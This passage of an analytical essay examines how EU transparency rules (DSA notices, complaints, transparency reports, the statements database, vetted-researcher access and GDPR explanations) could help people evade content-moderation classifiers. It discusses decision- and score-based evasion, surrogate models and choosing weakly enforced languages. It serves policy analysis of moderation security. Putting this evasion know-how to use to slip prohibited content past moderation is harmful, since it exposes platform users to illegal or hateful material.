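Without notices, the user would probably stop after replacing "poisoned" with "finished off", because the post would stay up and the user wouldn't know that the site was hiding it from most readers. If the site notifies the user that it has demoted this version, the user keeps "finished off", because demotion is milder than removal, and changes another word.

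The notices let the user distinguish three outcomes instead of two. Suppose that, of every 100 versions the user might try, the site would remove 50, demote 30 and accept 20. Without notices, a version that stays up has a 40% chance of having been accepted. With notices, the user can identify all 20 accepted versions. The average information the user gets from each attempt rises from 1 bit to about 1.5 bits.

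This mainly helps decision-based attacks, which build on versions the platform has accepted. The range of scores that leads to demotion also gives the attacker an intermediate target, as severity levels do. If a site only removed or accepted posts, its notices would not provide such a target.

The notices help score-based attacks much less. Replacing "nurse" with "carer" lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.91, but the two notices are identical, so the user can't rank words by their effect. An attacker who wants to train a surrogate model can use each notice as a labelled example that includes the rule the post broke, but collecting thousands of them would take months, and the attacker would accumulate thousands of violations. An attacker who blurs an image once and hopes it passes doesn't need any feedback.

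### How informative real statements are

In practice, statements often contain less than the act requires. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on the copies that platforms submit to a public EU database. Platforms tend to cite a breach of their terms without saying which term the post broke or how. They rarely fill in the field for a link to the rule, and when they label a post illegal, they usually don't explain why. Kaushal and colleagues found that of the 131 million statements platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023, 99.8% cited the platforms' terms and 0.2% cited the law.

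The notices users received may have been more detailed than the database entries. For example, the act requires platforms to tell users how they can challenge a decision, but the database form has no field for this.

Vague statements probably harm honest users more than attackers. An honest user needs to know which rule a post broke, and how, to correct it or contest its removal. An attacker already knows what the post means and mostly wants to know whether the platform removed it, demoted it or left it alone, which is clear even from a vague statement. The information about automation would also be useful if platforms reported it consistently.

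On 5 July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court (2024) decided a case in which X had given a user almost no explanation for restricting his account. In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) identifies the user as Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist. In October 2023 Mekić posted a news item about criticism of an EU plan to combat child sexual abuse material. X then temporarily restricted his whole account. It stopped suggesting his name, left his posts out of search results and no longer showed them in the timelines of people who didn't follow him. He found out about the restriction from other users.

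X argued that it had explained the restriction in three messages. The first, in October, was a standard reply that did not mention a restriction. The second, in November, described in general terms X's automated checks for child sexual exploitation, but X could not prove that Mekić had received it. In the third, in January 2024, X's lawyer identified the post and wrote that it had not broken the rules and that X had lifted the restriction.

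The court found that none of these messages met the requirements of Article 17. Its list of what was missing included the extent of the restriction and the ways to challenge it, but not a score. X had argued that Article 17 didn't apply because it had restricted an account rather than specific posts. The court disagreed, since hiding the account also hid the posts. It also didn't accept the enormous number of posts on X as an excuse.

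The District Court of Amsterdam found in its reasoning that X had breached Article 17 of the Digital Services Act. It refused to issue a formal declaration because Mekić by then knew why X had restricted him, although Golunova (2024) reports in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* that the court declared a breach. The court also awarded him $1.87 of his subscription fee for breach of contract, although Leerssen calls this the first damages award under the Digital Services Act.

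For three months, Mekić did not know which post had caused the restriction. An attacker in the same position couldn't have connected a change in wording with its result. But an attacker could learn from the November message that X has safeguards meant to keep these checks from restricting journalists and researchers, so the result may depend on who posts as well as on the wording.

### Complaints and outside disputes

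Under Article 20, users also have at least six months to challenge a restriction by complaining to the platform, free of charge. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds to conclude that the post broke no rule, the platform must reverse its decision. The platform can't leave complaints entirely to automated systems and must have appropriately qualified staff supervise the decisions. The recitals refer to human review, but Article 20 doesn't specify how closely a person must examine each complaint.

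An attacker can use a complaint as a query, but it is slow and tests a human reviewer rather than the classifier. Wording designed to fool the classifier is of little use against a person who reads the post, and the answer doesn't show how close the post was to the classifier's threshold. The attacker benefits mainly if the reviewer mistakenly restores a prohibited post, because there is then no need to keep searching for wording that gets past the classifier.

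Article 23 requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints, and then to temporarily stop processing their complaints if they continue. The recitals define a complaint as manifestly unfounded if a layperson would recognize it as unfounded without any analysis. Complaints about posts that use obscure code words might not meet that definition, so an attacker might be able to keep submitting them for some time.

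Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, free or for a nominal fee. The body must normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in highly complex cases, and its decision doesn't bind the platform. The platform can refuse to take part if a dispute about the same content on the same grounds has already been resolved. At 90 days per decision, an attacker who needed 50 decisions in sequence to probe a classifier would wait more than 12 years.

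Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21 but not from Article 17. If the film site belonged to a small company, it would have to explain each removal to the user but wouldn't have to set up a complaints system.

### Explanations under data-protection law

The GDPR limits when companies can make solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. The recitals give automated recruitment and refusals of online credit as examples. A person affected by such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Removing a single post may not have a significant enough effect to qualify.

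In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, gave her a score and told her it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The score indicated very good credit, so it did not explain the refusal.

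An Austrian court had already ruled that this explanation was inadequate. An expert for another court thought the company should disclose its formula, the value it gave each factor and a list of scores from the surrounding year. The Court of Justice instead held that people are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard.

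Companies can't avoid the duty simply by claiming trade secrets, according to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm, but must explain* describes how the company may have to give the information to an authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

An explanation in words could help an attacker more than a score. If a platform said only that it considers a post's text and the account's earlier violations, a user would learn little about how to reword the post. But if it said that the word "poisoned" led to the removal, an attacker would know which word to replace without testing the others. Honest users would also find the specific explanation more helpful, so a platform can't easily give them useful reasons without helping attackers.

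The day before the ruling under the Digital Services Act, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) decided a separate GDPR case between Mekić and X. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court ordered X to explain the factors behind the automated restriction and to provide information about "reputation scores", labels and an internal system called Guano, which records monitoring actions on an account. X faced a penalty of €4,000 a day if it failed to comply. It supplied some information in August 2024 and challenged the decision. In April 2026, NL Times reported that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had also ruled that Mekić was entitled to see the personal data X held on him.

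This order came closer to giving a user a score than anything in Article 17, although a reputation score presumably describes an account rather than a post. Such a score could still show an attacker which of several accounts X trusted most. But X took a month to answer Mekić's first request, and he considered the answer inadequate. At one answer a month, a 50-step search would take more than four years.

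### Whether a company may hide its scores

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* that EU law may prevent companies from returning decisions without scores. Their paper describes an attack on services that compare two photographs of faces. They used the scores from 100 comparisons to generate an artificial face that looked different from the target person but that the service would accept as a match. In their most successful test against Amazon's service, the attack worked about 99% of the time at the default threshold.

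Returning only "accept" or "reject" is a straightforward defence, according to Kim and colleagues, but they warn that it "may violate" the EU's AI Act and the GDPR. They argue that both laws require explanations and that companies usually provide these as confidence scores. They cite no article of either law and no court decision.

The Austrian case is strong evidence against the GDPR part of this claim, because Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed the score and still failed to explain its decision. A score alone doesn't describe how a company used a person's data, and the company can give that description without disclosing a score. The right to an explanation also belongs to the person whom the decision affects, rather than to every customer who submits an image. Kim and colleagues don't identify any provision of the AI Act that requires a score.

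A narrower claim is more plausible. If a platform stores a score for each post with the author's account, the author might argue that the score is personal data and request a copy. The reported order against X covered reputation scores and labels, so it doesn't settle whether a platform must hand over the scores of individual posts.

If such requests succeeded, a month's delay would protect the platform less than it seems, because one request could cover many posts. An attacker could publish several versions of a sentence, each with a different word removed, and then request all the scores at once to learn which words matter. The attack by Kim and colleagues similarly collects its 100 scores in a single batch, without waiting for one result before choosing the next image. An attacker on a platform would still have to publish every version and risk repeated removals, and the platform might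 have retrained its classifier by the time the scores arrived. A platform could avoid such requests by deleting each score soon after acting on the post, but it would lose a record that could help it investigate its own mistakes.

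## What EU law publishes and what it opens to researchers, auditors and regulators

Users can learn about their own posts from notices and data requests. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to publish information about their moderation as a whole, which attackers can read. Auditors, regulators and approved researchers can obtain more, and some of that material would be much more useful for evading a classifier than anything in the public reports.

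### What platforms must publish

Article 14 of the act requires platforms to describe their moderation tools in their terms and conditions, including their use of algorithms and human review. The description must be in plain language, but the article doesn't require model names, scores or thresholds.

An attacker may learn more from Article 23, which requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning, and to explain in their terms how they decide on a suspension and how long it lasts. Platforms have to consider the number of illegal posts, their share of everything the user posted, how serious they were and, where possible, the user's intention. An attacker could use these explanations to estimate how many removals an account might have before the platform suspends it. The article covers only manifestly illegal content, so a platform can treat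 other breaches of its rules differently.

Article 15 requires platforms to report on their moderation at least once a year. Reports must explain what the platforms use automated tools for and give indicators of the tools' accuracy and "possible rate of error". Small companies are exempt. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months. Article 42 also requires them to break down the accuracy figures and the number of moderators by official EU language.

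Under Article 42, very large platforms can remove information from their published risk assessments and audit reports if it could expose security weaknesses. This exception doesn't cover the accuracy figures.

### The error figures published in 2026

The European Commission introduced common templates for these reports in July 2025, and the first reports to use them cover the second half of that year. The table shows the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected from eight platforms. The last column is calculated from the other three.

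| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | At most 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
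| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

TikTok's figures illustrate the calculation. With a recall of 93.8%, the system misses 62 of every 1,000 violations. With a precision of 97.6%, it also flags about 23 harmless items, for a total of 85 errors. Accuracy is 91.8%, so those errors are 8.2% of all items, and the total is about 1,037. Violations therefore make up 96% of the test set.

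This assumes that TikTok used the standard definitions and measured all three figures on the same items. If so, its recall can't be the share of all prohibited videos that its systems catch, because most videos on TikTok don't break the rules. The figure probably describes violations that TikTok had already found by some means, so a prohibited video that nobody noticed wouldn't count as a miss. That would fit Social Media Today's description of the same 93.8% as the share of violating content that automated systems acted on without human review.

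Facebook's and YouTube's figures imply test sets in which violations were rare, as they are among ordinary posts. Facebook's recall of 52% may come from a harder test than TikTok's 94%, so it doesn't show that Facebook's classifiers are worse.

Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same items. Its precision and recall imply about 111 errors for every 1,000 violations. If those errors were 16% of the test set, the set would contain only about 690 items, fewer than the 1,000 violations alone. Snapchat may have combined results from different sets or used its own definitions.

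The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts. Trujillo and colleagues say in one place that LinkedIn reported on 22 languages and in another that it reported by country. Country figures are a poor substitute for language figures because a figure for Belgium, for example, would combine posts in Dutch, French and other languages.

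These overall figures don't measure resistance to deliberate evasion, so a classifier with high recall may still miss most violations that an attacker has reworded.

### The database of moderation decisions

Article 24 requires all but small platforms to send their statements of reasons to the Commission for a public database. Each entry gives details such as the type of content, the category of violation and the use of automation, but doesn't include the post or identify its author. The eight platforms submitted about 630 million entries for the second half of 2025.

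The database and the platforms' reports should give the same number of actions for each platform. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for actions that platforms took on their own initiative against breaches of their terms.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
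| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Someone who used only the database would conclude that YouTube rarely acts against users' videos and comments. X submits entries only about illegal content, so its ordinary enforcement doesn't appear. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams at X prepare the two kinds of disclosure, because X's report was among the best of the eight and its database entries were the worst.

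Platforms are supposed to submit entries without undue delay. LinkedIn usually did so on the day of the decision, while the median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X.

Vague entries can also hide what a platform did. In *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025) studied 1.58 billion entries from March to October 2024 to see whether platforms changed their moderation around the European Parliament election. They found no clear change, but they usually couldn't tell whether sudden increases in moderation were related to the election. On 10 May, for example, TikTok suspended many accounts and gave only generic reasons.

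LinkedIn's entries for 11 September were more informative. They carried a specific label for harm to civic discourse or elections, and their dates showed that users had posted the comments around mid-July, when the new Parliament elected the Commission's president, so Shahi and colleagues could connect this increase to the elections with some confidence. Platforms could make the database much more useful to researchers by using such labels more often, and an attacker would learn very little from the labels.

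### What an attacker can learn from totals

The reports could show an attacker which language has the weakest enforcement. Suppose the film site reported a recall of 90% for English and 55% for Portuguese, both measured on ordinary posts. An unaltered spoiler would have a 10% chance of getting past the classifier in English and a 45% chance in Portuguese. The attacker could choose Portuguese without querying the classifier, provided the intended readers understood it.

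The number of moderators for each language may suggest where human review is slow or rare. However, Meta counted all its moderators as proficient in English, and X reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

Anyone can also use the database to calculate how long posts had been online before a platform acted. For Pinterest, the median was 372 days in the second half of 2025. Pinterest may have been checking old images, and the figure leaves out prohibited images it never caught, so the median doesn't mean that new prohibited images typically stay up for a year.

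Totals don't help an attacker find wording that gets past a classifier. An attacker choosing between "poisoned" and "finished off" needs to know how the classifier responds to each, and a half-yearly error rate doesn't distinguish between them. The site might also have replaced its classifier by the time the next report appeared. The database would have no entry for a version the site accepted, and the entry for one it removed would add little to the notice the attacker had already received.

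### Audits and risk assessments

Article 37 requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors can demand all relevant data, enter the company's premises and ask questions. A firm can't do the audit if it sold the company non-audit services related to the audited matters in the previous year, or if it has audited the company for more than ten years in a row.

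These powers seem broad enough to cover a classifier's design and scores, for instance if an auditor needs them to check a reported error rate. But the audit assesses whether the platform complies with the act, so an auditor could confirm that the platform calculated its recall correctly without testing how easily someone could evade the classifier.

Under Article 34, very large platforms must also assess the risks of their services every year. They have to consider how their moderation systems affect those risks and how people might deliberately manipulate the service, for example through fake accounts or automation. The article doesn't mention adversarial examples, but a network of bots that tests hundreds of wordings would fit its description of manipulation. Article 35 lists testing and adapting algorithms among the possible ways to reduce these risks.

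A useful assessment might report how many attempts an attacker needs to get a hateful post past a classifier. The platform would have good reason to remove that figure from the public version, because it would show which classifiers are easiest to evade. The platform would still have to send the complete report to regulators.

People can also manipulate a platform without evading any classifier. *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) describes allegations about Romania's 2024 presidential election. A network of accounts reportedly promoted one candidate on TikTok with positive comments, which helped his content appear in search recommendations, and at least one undisclosed influencer campaign took place. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round, citing possible foreign interference. Many of the comments may have contained nothing that a classifier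 examining them one at a time should flag.

### What regulators can demand

Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator responsible for the act. Article 40 lets the Commission and the coordinator in the country where a very large platform has its main EU establishment demand the data they need to check compliance. They can also require the platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms.

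Article 69 allows the Commission to inspect a company's premises and require explanations of its algorithms and computer systems. Under Article 72, it can order access to databases and algorithms and appoint outside experts to help. The Commission could probably use these powers to have experts test a classifier on new posts, although neither article specifically mentions such tests.

The act lets regulators learn far more about a classifier than the public can. They may use the data they obtain under Article 40 only to monitor and assess compliance, and they must take trade secrets and the security of the service into account.

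### What vetted researchers can request

According to guidance from the European Commission (2025), Article 40 gives researchers two kinds of access. They can study posts and other data that are already public, even without a university affiliation. If a Digital Services Coordinator approves them as "vetted researchers" under the act, they can also request internal data.

Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge. Their project must study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or what platforms do to reduce those risks. Research on how people evade a hate speech classifier could qualify, since some hate speech is illegal.

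*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for researchers to request data. According to CRC, Bulgaria's communications regulator, it entered into force on 29 October 2025. Its examples of data that researchers can request include data on "algorithmic or other content moderation systems and processes", such as records of changes to those systems. The examples also include archives of moderated content and the results of tests on new features.

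The examples don't include confidence scores or model weights, but the list isn't exhaustive. If a platform stores each post's score, a researcher could argue that a project needs those scores. With access, the researcher could check whether the classifier scores the same insult higher in one dialect than in another. Archives may also contain many near-identical posts, and comparing their scores would show how much small changes in wording affect the score, without sending the classifier new queries.

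Researchers would find it harder to get permission to run new posts through the classifier. Article 40 gives them access to data, and the score of a post that nobody has submitted doesn't exist yet. The delegated regulation gives this as an example of why a platform might say it can't provide data. A researcher could reply that the platform can easily produce the score, but it is unclear from the text whether it must.

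Researchers also have to specify the data they want without knowing what a platform stores. Goanta and colleagues call this a standoff, because the platform knows what it has and expects a precise request. The delegated regulation reduces the problem by requiring platforms to publish catalogues of their data. But the catalogues don't have to be complete, and platforms should consider security when they write them, so a platform might leave out its stored scores for security reasons. Researchers can still request data that isn't in the catalogue if they suspect it exists.

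Researchers can use an archive of removed posts to find wrongful removals, but not missed violations. To check a platform's recall, they also need a sample of the posts it left up, and people have to judge which of those break the rules. Tessa and colleagues propose checking the public database against platforms' internal data and using AI models to classify the posts. Those models could miss some of the same disguised posts as the platform's classifier, so people would still need to review a sample.

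### Security conditions and objections

The Digital Services Coordinator decides how researchers receive the data. A platform can send researchers less sensitive data directly. For more sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse the data without receiving a copy. The environment's operator must minimise the risk of unauthorised copying or removal, give each researcher an individual login, and keep records of who used it. The coordinator can also consider confidentiality agreements, encryption and plans for destroying the data.

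The operator must provide enough computing power for the project, and platforms shouldn't restrict the researchers' choice of analytical tools. A researcher might therefore be able to train a surrogate model on posts and their scores inside the environment. Because an attacker could also use such a model, the coordinator would have to consider whether the researcher could take the model out or only the test results.

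A platform can ask the coordinator to change a request on two grounds: that it doesn't have access to the data, or that sharing the data would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or its protection of confidential information, including trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the purpose of the request. If a researcher asked for exact scores, the platform could offer severity levels instead.

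When a platform cites security or confidentiality, the coordinator considers how well the platform has supported the claim, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the access conditions would reduce the risk. The European Commission adds that commercial considerations don't justify an automatic refusal but may justify stricter conditions. For example, a trade secret could be a reason to keep data in a secure environment without being enough to justify withholding it.

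If the platform disagrees with the coordinator's decision, it can propose mediation at its own expense. The coordinator doesn't have to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails. The table shows how long each step can take.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---:|
| Coordinator assesses the application | 80 working days |
| Platform asks for changes | 15 days |
| Coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days |
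| Platform proposes mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |

Together these steps take nearly eight months. The coordinator can extend the first step in justified cases, and the platform then has a further period to deliver the data. Court proceedings could add more time.

### How restricted information could reach an attacker

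Every additional person who can see a classifier's scores adds some risk of a leak. But platforms' own staff already have access, and internal documents can become public without researchers being involved. The Wall Street Journal's 2023 report on Meta's thresholds drew on internal documents, two years before the delegated regulation took effect.

A large leaked archive of posts with their scores would be much more useful to an attacker than a leaked threshold, because the attacker could train a surrogate on it without making any queries. Secure environments reduce this risk mainly by making the archive difficult to copy, although a researcher could still remember or write down a few examples.

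Publication is a more predictable way for weaknesses to become known, because vetted researchers must make their results public. A paper could reveal that a classifier misses most insults misspelled in a particular way. Researchers could reduce the harm by informing the platform first and leaving out examples that still work. Readers would still learn of the weakness, but if the same trick worked a year later, they would also know that the platform had failed to fix it.

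Coordinators also publish an overview of each data request, including the research topic, the platform, the data requested and the access conditions. An attacker could learn from the overview that a platform stores scores, but not what the scores are.

A spammer would find it easier to attack a classifier by buying more accounts than by posing as a researcher. Posing as a researcher would require a research organisation and an explanation of the project's funding, take months, and leave a record of every login. A hostile government might have the necessary patience and institutions, and the delegated regulation allows coordinators extra time to examine risks to the EU's security.

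### Enforcement of researcher access

The Commission's first enforcement actions on researcher access concerned public data. Tessa and colleagues report that its proceedings against X covered access to this data as well as other suspected breaches. They also summarize complaints that platforms generally, not only X, had application forms that were hard to find, eligibility rules that were too strict, and slow, vague answers.

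In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, one of which concerned the same kind of access. These cases did not decide whether a platform must share classifier scores or other internal data with vetted researchers.

Requests for internal data started much later. If a researcher applied on the day the delegated regulation took effect, the coordinator's assessment could last until February 2026, and an objection and mediation could delay the final decision until that summer. The researcher would still have to analyse the data, so even without further delays, the first published findings could easily take until late 2026 or later.

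Many applications also go to the same few regulators. Goanta and colleagues expected Ireland and the Netherlands to receive most applications, because most very large platforms have their main EU establishments there, and warned that the authorities could become overloaded. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, also anticipates a high volume.

According to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), platforms have also restricted access to their data to prevent competing AI companies from training models on it without permission. Under the delegated regulation, that concern could justify a secure environment but not an automatic refusal. In 2026 Trujillo and colleagues still described substantial barriers to researcher access, although the studies they cited had begun before the new procedure took effect.
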